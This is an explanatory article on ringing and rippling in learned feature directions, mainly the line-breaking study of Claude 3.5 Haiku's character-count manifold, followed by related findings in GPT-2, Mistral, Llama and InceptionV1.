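# Ringing and rippling among learned feature directions in neural networks

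## Activations, learned features and the two patterns

Ringing and rippling are two descriptions of one geometric pattern inside neural networks. The pattern can appear when a network stores an ordered quantity, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text, and gives each value its own vector. Neighbouring values have similar vectors, values further apart have vectors that point in partly opposite directions, and values still further apart have mildly similar vectors again. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the pattern. It is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

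### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer revises that list. The list at one layer for one token position is an *activation vector*. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space, with a length and a direction, and most of what follows concerns directions.

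The usual measure for comparing two directions is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activation vector of interest is usually the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from this running total through a linear map (a multiplication by a matrix) and adds its own result back. In symbols, the stream after layer ℓ is

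h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the starting vector, Attnₖ is the output of the k-th attention module, which carries information between token positions, and MLPₖ is the output of the k-th multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual numbers in the list have no special status in this arrangement, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is no special reason for any one number to mean something by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions or larger shapes instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accordingly defines a feature broadly, as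 a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. Under this definition, a feature can be a single direction or a curve.

### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more than d features, some of their directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call storing more features than dimensions *superposition*. They call the unwanted overlap *interference*, which makes other features look slightly active when one is active. For example, five arrows spaced at equal angles in a plane can represent five features in two dimensions, but each arrow has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

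Overlap does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once, because the network then seldom has many active features to tell apart. The values of a single quantity are an extreme case. A line cannot be both 42 and 97 characters long, so the network never has to separate the vectors for those two lengths from a sum. It is not fully settled whether superposition explains what researchers see in large language models, even though the term is used often. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis.

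### Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and probes

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the version on which much later work builds. It consists of two formulas. For an activation vector x, the feature activations are

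f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

The encoder first subtracts a fixed offset, b_dec, from the activation vector. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row per feature, to get one score per feature. It adds a second offset, b_enc, to the scores, and the function ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. In a well-trained SAE, this leaves most features at exactly zero for any given token. The decoder starts from b_dec and adds, for each active feature, its *decoder direction* dᵢ multiplied by its activation fᵢ. Suppose a token sits 50 characters into its line and two position features respond to it, with activations 0.6 and 0.4. They contribute 0.6 d₁ + 0.4 d₂ to the reconstruction, and features for the token's other properties supply the rest.

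Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation vector has entries. For vectors of 512 numbers, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

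ReLU never returns a negative number, so a feature can add its decoder direction to the reconstruction but can never subtract it. The encoder row that detects a feature may differ from the feature's decoder direction. "Ringing among learned features" refers to ringing among their decoder directions.

A *crosscoder* extends the same idea over several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic form in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Its encoder adds up contributions from every layer before applying ReLU, and each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it helps to rebuild. They also tried a "weakly causal" variant, in which a feature reads from only one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. The line-breaking study used crosscoders of this type. A feature about text position, for example, would be one dictionary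 entry with one activation per token, but its decoder direction could change from layer to layer. Comparing a crosscoder's decoder directions therefore requires fixing the layer.

To train a *linear probe*, a researcher chooses a quantity in advance, labels each activation vector with its true value, and fits a linear predictor to the labelled examples. Some probes output a number directly, such as an estimate of the character count. Others treat each value as a class and learn one weight vector per class, so 150 possible counts give 150 probe vectors. Unlike an SAE, which may find features that nobody had in mind, a probe can find only what its labels describe. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

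### From single values to a curve

A feature's *tuning curve* plots its average activation against the value of a quantity it seems to respond to. A position feature might be inactive up to the 35th character of a line, peak at the 45th and drop back to zero by the 55th. A family of such features, each active on its own stretch, *tiles* the range. If the tuning curves grow wider at larger values, the family shows *dilation*.

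The activation vectors can also be grouped by value. For the character count, this means averaging the vectors of all tokens at character 1, then those of all tokens at character 2, and so on up to 150. Averaging cancels most of what the tokens do not share, such as their meanings. If the averages change smoothly from one count to the next, they trace a curve, called the *feature manifold* of the character count. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue.) For the months of the year, one might expect a closed loop, since January follows December.

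Such a curve lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, too many to draw. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and a plot along the top three shows the curve where it varies most. If 150 vectors of several thousand numbers each vary almost entirely within six directions, PCA will find those six. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

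The other standard picture is the *similarity matrix*, a square table of the cosine similarities between every pair of vectors in an ordered set. In the table for character counts, the entry in row 40 and column 45 is the cosine similarity between the vectors for 40 and 45. The diagonal is all ones because each vector is compared with itself, and the table is symmetric. Researchers can build the matrix from average activation vectors, probe vectors or decoder directions, and a claim about it is incomplete unless they specify which they used.

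### Storing a number from 1 to 150

The simplest scheme places every vector along one axis, with length proportional to the number, so the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. The vectors differ only in length, so every entry of the similarity matrix is 1. Gurnee and colleagues explain why this scheme suits a transformer badly. The gap between neighbours, such as 41 and 42, has to exceed the noise in the activations, so fitting in 150 values requires an enormous range of lengths. With a smaller range, the gaps would be too small to distinguish. Transformers also normalise their vectors before most layers, which removes much of the difference in length.

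At the other extreme, each of the 150 values could have its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. No two values would interfere, but a single quantity would take up 150 dimensions. The order of the values would also be lost, because 42 would be exactly as far from 43 as from 150. This would work poorly for a network whose estimate of the count is slightly off, since a small error would put the representation as far from the correct one as a large error would.

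A curve through a few dimensions lies between these extremes. All the vectors can have about the same length, so nothing depends on size. Neighbouring values have similar vectors, so a small error in the estimate stays small, and distant values have vectors far enough apart to distinguish. On a single axis, a linear map can only stretch or flip the numbers, and an added offset only shifts them, but in two or more dimensions a linear map can also rotate, and a suitable rotation slides the whole curve along itself. The drawback is that the values are not independent, since 150 vectors in, say, six dimensions must overlap.

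### Ringing and rippling

*Ringing* is how this overlap appears in the similarity matrix, as stripes of negative and positive similarity that alternate on either side of the diagonal. In the row for 70 characters, the entry at column 70 is 1. The entries fall smoothly on both sides, so 68 and 72 still have high similarity to 70. Farther out, the entries cross zero and reach a shallow trough, where the vectors point somewhat against the vector for 70. They then climb back above zero to a second hump, much lower than the central peak. Some matrices have another dip and a fainter hump beyond that. The row for 71 looks almost the same but is shifted one column, so the troughs and humps of successive rows form stripes parallel to the diagonal. With dilation, the stripes spread apart towards the larger values. A row that falls below zero and never turns back up does not count as ringing.

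The term "ringing" comes from signal processing, where it means a transient oscillation in response to a sharp peak or jump. The textbook case is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of a limited number of smooth waves approximates a sudden step, it overshoots at the step and oscillates on both sides of it. Gurnee and colleagues use the term in the same sense. In a similarity matrix, the sharp peak is the diagonal, and the oscillation is across differences in value rather than over time.

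*Rippling* is the oscillation of the curve itself. As the value increases, the curve's coordinates in its low-dimensional subspace rise and fall, so in a three-dimensional plot the curve weaves up and down as it goes round.

An idealised example has both properties in plain view. Suppose that a network stored a compass bearing θ as five numbers: 1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ and √2 sin 2θ. Apart from the constant, each coordinate is a *Fourier mode*, a sine or cosine wave of one frequency along the quantity. As the bearing goes once round the compass, two of the coordinates complete one wave and two complete two waves, and that is the rippling. Every vector has the same length, and the cosine similarity of two bearings depends only on the angle between them:

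| Difference in bearing | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.75 |
| 60° | 0.20 |
| 90° | −0.20 |
| 120° | −0.20 |
| 150° | 0.05 |
| 180° | 0.20 |

These figures are half of one row of the similarity matrix, and they show ringing. They also depend on whether the vectors are centred. PCA starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors, which here removes the constant coordinate. The similarity is then −0.50 at 90° and returns only to zero at 180°. Matrices from centred and uncentred vectors are therefore not directly comparable.

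The two patterns are closely linked. If the vectors all have length 1, each row of the similarity matrix is the curve's coordinate along one of its own vectors. The row for 70 shows how far the curve extends in the direction of the vector for 70 as the count runs from 1 to 150, so if the values in that row go up and down, the curve does too. The full matrix determines the curve's shape completely, up to rotation and reflection. A plot of the curve usually shows only three of the dimensions, while the matrix includes all of them but is harder to imagine as a shape. The matrix can also be drawn for a handful of decoder directions, which are too few to trace a curve by themselves.

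Gurnee and colleagues point out that ringing is what the superposition literature calls interference. The overlaps line up in stripes because the values of a quantity have a natural order in which to list them. Unrelated features have no such order, so their overlaps would be scattered over the matrix with no visible pattern.

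## Position in a line of text

Source code, emails, court rulings and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A language model that continues such a document has to produce a newline token whenever the next word would run past the limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well. Gurnee and colleagues traced its computation from the lengths of individual tokens to the newline it produces.

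### The task and the test texts

The model receives tokens as numbers without character counts, and it can infer the width limit only from where earlier lines ended. To tell whether the next word fits on the current line, it has to combine the width of those earlier lines, the number of characters already in the current line and the length of the next word.

The study repeatedly uses an example text whose lines are limited to 50 characters. Its last, unfinished line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The obvious continuation, "aluminum" with a space before it and a full stop after it, needs ten more characters and does not fit, so Haiku predicts a newline. In a parallel text about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it.

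For systematic measurements, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, always breaking between words. Every token then has a known *character count*, the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. Haiku adapts to each width, and by the third line it assigns a high probability to newlines in the right places.

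### Ten features with widening tuning curves

The first sign of a position code came from a dictionary of 10 million features, which the researchers had trained on Haiku as a weakly causal crosscoder, not as a plain SAE. Two of its features were active on the word "called" in the example. One seemed to respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. (These are rough ranges, since the line is only 42 characters long at that point.)

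To find the rest of the family, the researchers averaged every feature's activation over all tokens with the same count. They kept the features whose averages changed strongly and smoothly as the count grew. Ten features in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) met this test. Their tuning curves overlap so that two features are active for most counts, and together the ten cover the range from 1 to 150. Dictionaries of other sizes gave similar tuning curves.

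The curves also show dilation, meaning that features later in the line cover longer stretches. Human and animal perception of number has the same property, since 10 and 15 objects are easier to tell apart than 110 and 115. Gurnee and colleagues also compare these features to place cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular place.

### Averages, probes and the number of dimensions

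The overlap between the features suggested they were pieces of something continuous. To see it directly, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these vectors. In a plot of the first three components, the vectors lie on a curve that looks like a helix. In the next three, the curve twists in a more complicated way.

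The 95% refers only to the averages, not to the activation vectors of single tokens. It therefore shows how many dimensions the count mainly occupies, but not how much of the residual stream the count accounts for.

The researchers rebuilt each activation vector from the ten features alone, averaged the rebuilt vectors by count, and plotted the results in the same six dimensions. Although only two or three features are active at a time, the resulting curve closely follows the original curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. As the count moves from one feature's range into the next, the first feature's activation falls while the second's rises, and the weighted sum moves along an arc between their decoder directions.

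The third view of the count comes from 150 logistic probes trained together as a classifier. After layer 1, their root mean squared error is 5 characters, so the representation itself seems somewhat noisy, which fits the features' broad tuning curves. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance among the 150 weight vectors. This is less than for the averages, probably because fitting a classifier adds noise to each weight vector.

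A much simpler linear probe, which outputs the count as one number, also does well, with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe's output accounts for, so 1 is perfect. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would mean a typical error of about 5 characters, no worse than the 150-way classifier's. This result alone doesn't show that Haiku stores the count along a single axis.

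A linear probe's success does not show that the points lie along a straight line. The probe finds the best single direction for reading a quantity, and a curve can have such a direction without lying along it. Consider an idealised helix, shaped like a spiral staircase, with a radius of 3 and several full turns, whose height rises evenly from −1 to 1. The height gives the position exactly, so a linear probe would score an R² of 1. But the height accounts for less than 4% of the variance among the points, and the rest comes from the circular movement.

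The variance among the averages is a better test. If Haiku encoded position along a single axis, the first principal component would capture nearly all of that variance. The similarity matrix would also show no ringing, because its entries would all be 1, or 1 and −1 after centring.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the measurements in several openly available models and found the opposite mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B. The one-number probe reached an R² of only 0.79 at its best layer, although three principal components captured 97% of the variance among the average vectors. The probe's score depends on how much individual tokens scatter around the curve, but averaging removes most of that scatter.

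Gurnee and colleagues began with one-number probes and made little progress. They did not yet know that the model represents the character count separately from the line width, or that it represents the width mainly at newline tokens. The crosscoder features led them to both facts.

### Ringing in the count vectors

The similarity matrices for the average vectors, the probe weights and the decoder directions all show ringing. The probes' responses also show it. When the researchers averaged every probe's output over tokens of each count, each probe responded most strongly to its own count, less to nearby counts, and somewhat more again to counts further away. In the plot of all 150 response curves, this pattern appears as a diagonal band that widens towards the larger counts, with two faint bands on each side.

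The three matrices all describe the same activations, so they do not confirm the ringing independently. But different things could have distorted them. A classifier is trained to distinguish its classes from one another, so some negative similarity between its weight vectors is expected. The averages involve no classifier, and the decoder directions were learned without labels, although the researchers needed labels to pick out the ten. Since the ringing appears in all three matrices, fitting the classifier cannot be its only source.

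The decoder matrix is the coarsest of them. It samples the curve at only ten points and so contains 45 distinct pairs, compared with 11,175 for the 150 averages. Adjacent decoder directions are about 15 counts apart on average, so the matrix would not show a wave that completed a full cycle between them. The spacing is also uneven because of dilation, and moving one row down covers more characters late in the line than early. The matrix can show that the similarities fall below zero and rise again, but measuring the distance between stripes in characters requires the averages or the probes.

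The ringing becomes more pronounced over the first few layers. The researchers trained separate probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and compared the rows of the similarity matrices for counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak gets narrower and the secondary humps get higher. Because the humps grow as the count becomes more precise, they don't appear to be an error that later layers correct.

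### How attention heads build the count

The sharpening is the work of *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention module. At each token, a head multiplies the current activation vector by a matrix W_Q to get a *query*, and multiplies the vector of every token so far by a matrix W_K to get *keys*. The dot product of the query with a key is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

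weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The head then passes the tokens' vectors through further matrices, averages them with these weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the early layers, attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as the multilayer perceptrons do.

For the first few tokens of a line, each counting head puts almost all its attention on the last newline. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far, and at about four characters per token this gives a rough character count. The head also adjusts the estimate up or down when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

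One head in layer 0, for example, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens. While it does, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, its default output points to a count of about 40, shifted down for short tokens and up for long ones.

Other heads make the switch at different distances. Each head in layer 0 moves its output along a nearly straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs is curved. The heads in layer 1 perform a similar calculation but can also use the rough count from layer 0. Taking the best-matching count from the outputs of five layer 0 heads gives an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raises it to 0.97.

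### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the curve in the activations plays a part in the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues first used ablation, which means deleting part of a representation and measuring the effect on the model. At one early layer, they set to zero the part of each activation vector that lies in the count subspace, which is spanned by the top principal components of the averages. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count subspace had a large effect on Haiku's prediction error only when the correct next token was a newline.

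Ablation can mislead when other features share the deleted directions. The researchers argue that this is less of a worry here, because sharing works best for features that are rarely active, and the character-count subspace is in use on nearly every token.

The second test replaced the count in the example text. Where the line is 42 characters long, they computed

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the activation vector, μ₄₂ is the average vector for count 42, and μ_c is the average for some other count c. This leaves the rest of the vector, such as the information about aluminium, in place. They made the change in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the earlier token's count six characters behind so that the two stayed consistent.

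The word and its full stop need ten characters, so they fit into the 50-character line only if the count is 40 or less. If Haiku relies on these vectors, its decision to break the line should depend on the substituted count c, and its prediction did change with c. Swapping only the six-dimensional part of the averages was enough to change the prediction. This is stronger evidence than the ablation, because an ablation can worsen predictions for many reasons, whereas here a specific false count changed the decision to break the line.

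The researchers also disrupted the count by changing only the text. In listings of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where a line's content may begin, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. Inserting "@@" into the example without altering the line's length drew part of these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much of the counting heads' attention each string diverted. The experiment supports the account of how the heads count but does not test the shape of the curve.

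A later experiment on another model limits what one can infer from such tests. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring error as the number of characters between the predicted break and the correct one. The average count vectors at layer 5 lie on a helix-like curve, and deleting its top three principal components increased the error sharply. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect. Up to this point, the result matches the one for Haiku.

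Todd and colleagues then trained Llama further in two ways. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. Training that only pulled the internal curve towards an ideal helix, with no reward for correct breaks, reduced it to 7.3. But when they copied just the improved helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from changes outside those three coordinates, although Llama's line breaking does depend on them.

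The tests did not isolate the ringing in either model, because deleting the subspace removes the whole count and substituting an average vector replaces all of it. The experiments show that Haiku uses the rippled curve to represent the count, but not whether a curve with weaker ripples would work less well.

### Matching the count to the line width

To use the count, Haiku has to compare it with the width of the line. At the newline tokens, another family of features represents this width by responding to the number of characters between one newline and the next. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, make the comparison. The query from the current token carries the count, and the key from an earlier newline carries the width.

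The researchers trained 150 more probes, one for each possible line width, and compared them with the count probes. In the residual stream, a count probe is most similar to the width probe for the same number, but the cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. They then multiplied the count probes by one boundary head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K. This raised the highest similarity to about 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. When they did the same with a randomly chosen head from the same layer, almost no structure remained.

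The head's matrices thus rotate the count curve onto the width curve with an offset. If the offset is 8, for example, a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 92 with a width of 100. The head then attends strongly to the newline whenever the line has about eight characters left, whatever its width.

The compass code from the previous section shows how a rotation can do this. Moving a bearing forward by 30 degrees rotates the pair of coordinates with one wave per circle by 30 degrees and the pair with two waves by 60 degrees, so the same matrix works for every bearing. Many rippled curves have no linear map that moves each point along the curve in this way, but curves built from Fourier modes do, and Haiku's count curve is close enough to one for this to work.

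With a one-axis code, the comparison would fail because the dot product would multiply the count by the width. A count of 40 in a 50-character line and a count of 25 in an 80-character line would both give 2,000, although the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 55.

The ringing remains after the rotation. Besides the main stripe of high similarity, the head's inner products contain fainter stripes where the count and the width are far apart. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the softmax makes the model robust to the fainter stripes because it exaggerates differences between scores. As an invented example, suppose a newline's score is ten times the cosine similarity, and the head's alternative is another token with a score of 5. At the main peak, where the similarity is 1, the newline gets over 99% of the attention. At a secondary peak with a similarity of 0.2, it gets about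 5%, and in a trough at −0.2 it gets less than 0.1%.

A hump one fifth as high as the peak thus shrinks to about one twentieth. This protection works only if the head has something better to attend to, since softmax weights always add up to 1. It also applies only to attention, so a component that read the count through a plain linear map would pick up the humps at full size.

Other models seem to make similar comparisons. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a goal length, and reports that its geometry is identical to a motif found earlier in a frontier model. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) reports that the strength of the rotation varies with the model's architecture.

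### Several heads with different offsets

A single boundary head can signal that the end of the line is near, but it cannot measure the distance well. As the number of characters remaining falls, the head's attention to the newline rises to a peak and then drops. Its output moves out along a nearly straight line and then back, so two different distances can produce the same output. For example, one of Haiku's heads gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining.

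Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their attention peaks at different distances. Together their response curves tile the range of characters remaining, much as the ten features tile the character count. The researchers describe the arrangement as "stereoscopic", although the heads usually come in sets of about three, with similar sets in several layers. In the set they examined most closely, each head's output changes most over a different range:

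| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each of the three heads produces outputs that lie almost along a line, but the lines point in different directions, and the outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points. If head 0 gives the same output for two distances, another head's output separates them. The first two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there had to be others, because one head could not produce the curvature, and then found them.

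They repeated both causal tests on this two-dimensional representation. As with the character count, deleting it had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. In the aluminium example, substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the newline prediction.

At about 90% of its depth, Haiku combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. The researchers found such a boundary from average vectors and tested it on real text. Given one token that should precede a newline and one that should not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. The curves for both quantities bend only moderately here. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because the vectors they examined at this depth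 cover only 1 to 15 characters instead of 150.

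## The same patterns in other quantities and other models

Several studies had found helices, circles and periodic similarities in other networks before the line-breaking study. Some plotted embeddings, which are vectors a network stores as parameters, while others averaged activations, trained probes or worked with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A rippled curve in one kind of vector is a reason to expect ringing in another kind, but it doesn't establish it. Ringing among decoder directions has the least evidence outside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

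### Position embeddings in GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learns a separate vector for every position in its input. The smallest version has 1,024 of these *position embeddings*, each with 768 numbers. Before the first layer, the model adds the vector for a token's position to the vector for the token itself. The position embeddings are parameters, so anyone can plot them without running text through the model.

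Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to this matrix. In the smallest model, three components explain about 90% of the variance, and the positions lie in order along a helix when plotted on those components. Yedidia then made the same plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but OpenAI's largest, whose curve is only loosely helical. Stanford's helices are shakier and have more turns, and Yedidia could not say why. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions stray from the helix, and leaving them out substantially raises the share of variance that three components explain.

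Other people had already noticed parts of this. A Reddit post pointed out that many single entries of the vectors, followed along the positions, look like sine waves. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between the table's rows rises and falls periodically. Yedidia remarks that the helix explains both observations, and a short calculation shows how. On an idealised helix, the point for position t is

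p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ht),

where r is the radius, ω the angle turned per position and h the rise per position. Two of the three coordinates are sine waves, and so is any fixed mixture of them. The dot product of the points for positions s and t is

p(s) · p(t) = r² cos(ω(s − t)) + h²st.

The cosine term depends only on the distance between the two positions and returns to its maximum after every full turn, which produces stripes parallel to the diagonal. The other term comes from the rise along the axis and changes slowly. If the rise is small, two positions one turn apart are almost as similar as a position is to itself. In Haiku's character count, by contrast, the secondary humps are much lower than the diagonal.

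Gurnee and colleagues count Yedidia's posts among the earliest observations of ringing in a similarity plot. That ringing is among GPT-2's own embeddings and involves no sparse autoencoder. Yedidia left open why GPT-2 learns a helix. Readers of the post guessed that the helix helps attention heads attend a fixed number of tokens back, because a single rotation moves every position back by the same amount. Haiku's boundary heads use a similar property, but for GPT-2 this was only a guess.

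A year later, Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same model. The SAE reconstructs the input to GPT-2 small's first layer. That input is the sum of the token and position embeddings, so every vector the SAE reconstructs includes the helix. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work for SAE features with a periodic structure that encode a token's absolute position. Periodic activity differs from ringing among decoder directions, because a feature that is active around positions 100, 400 and 700 has a periodic tuning curve whatever direction it adds to the reconstruction.

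### Circles for weekdays and months

The position table contains no information about what a text means. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, a larger open model, for curved structure in concepts that a model has to pick up from the text.

The search starts from the decoder directions. The simplest version links every pair of directions whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. It then rebuilds the activation vectors using only one cluster's features and applies PCA to the result. In GPT-2, one cluster yields the days of the week in circular order, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. Weekdays and months also form circles in Mistral 7B. The leading principal component is usually the overall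 strength of the activation, so the complete shape is closer to a cone, with the circle visible in later components.

A cluster could be a collection of simpler features that happen to have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, so the team scored each GPT-2 cluster on how close it came, and the three calendar clusters were among the closest. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that both models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

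The simplest case of this geometry is a circle, which uses one frequency and stores a value with angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). The cosine similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, Monday has an idealised similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday. The same figures apply in reverse order to Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

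In a matrix that lists the days from Monday to Sunday, this row falls below zero and comes back up only because Sunday is next to Monday. The rise can look like ringing, but the similarity falls all the way to the far side of the week in either direction. The curve also lies in a plane and has no ripple. A ripple needs at least one more frequency, as in the five-number compass code, where bearings 180° apart are more similar than bearings 90° apart.

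The circles in these plots do not rule out further waves, because Engels and colleagues show the planes in which the circular order is clearest, and a ripple would lie mostly in other components. Gurnee and colleagues see ripples in Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plots of colours, dates and years. They liken the shape to the seam of a baseball, which goes once round the ball while rising and falling twice.

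The calendar study found its clusters from the similarities between decoder directions, but its evidence for the circles is the shape of the rebuilt activations. It was not a search for ringing, because negative similarities never create a link.

### Curve detectors in an image model

The pattern also appears in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curved lines. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Curve Detectors* that each of these neurons responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and less and less as the curve turns away from it. Orientation is circular, like a compass bearing, and together the neurons tile all of it, much as Haiku's ten features tile the character count.

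Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network and tested the resulting features on artificial images of curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others filled gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations, so the learned features covered the circle more evenly than the neurons did. The evidence is a set of tuning curves, which show this coverage but don't measure the angles between decoder directions.

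Gurnee and colleagues credit a later piece by Gorton, *Curve detector manifolds in InceptionV1* (August 2024), with observing ripples in InceptionV1's curve detector features, as Chris Olah had predicted. They do not specify whether the ripples were in the features' directions or in their activations. Either way, this is the closest precedent for the result in Haiku, and it comes from a network that does not process text.

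### Token lengths and table cells in Haiku

Haiku contains other curves of this kind. One appears before the first layer, in the *embedding matrix*, the table from which every token gets its starting vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors by token length, from 1 to 14 characters. Three principal components capture 70% of the variance among the averages. The first two arrange the lengths in a circular pattern, and the third oscillates as the length increases.

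Token length has no natural cycle, since a 14-character token is not close in length to a 1-character token. Unlike the weekday circle, the circular arrangement of token lengths therefore cannot come from the quantity itself. The evidence for this arrangement is a rippled curve in a plot of averages. The researchers also found features in layer 0 for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges. These features are all inactive on certain common tokens, and the researchers suspect that features specific to those tokens represent their length instead.

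Ringing also appears in how a model represents position in a table. Markdown, a plain-text format, separates table cells with vertical bars. To predict a cell well, a model needs to know its row and column, because one column may contain only numbers, for example. Using 20 artificial tables, Gurnee and colleagues found features that are active mainly on the separators in particular rows or columns. They then trained probes for the row and column index on larger tables. The similarities between the probes' weight vectors show ringing, and in three dimensions the probes lie on a curve like the baseball seam.

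The evidence for ringing is weaker for the table indices than for the character count, where ringing also appears in the average vectors and the decoder directions. For the table indices it appears only in probes, so fitting the classifier could account for some of it.

Another family of features responds to how much room was left on a line when it broke, which helps Haiku predict the next word. If a line ended with nine characters to spare, a short word would have fitted, so the next line probably starts with a long one. The researchers measured only these features' activity, which shows tiling but provides no evidence for or against ringing.

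### The character count in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other groups cannot check the original measurements directly. Sinii and Balagansky therefore looked for the same count in models that anyone can download. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them all at 150 characters, whereas the Haiku study used 28 widths. Tokenisers differ in how they encode a line break, so they counted any token containing one as a newline.

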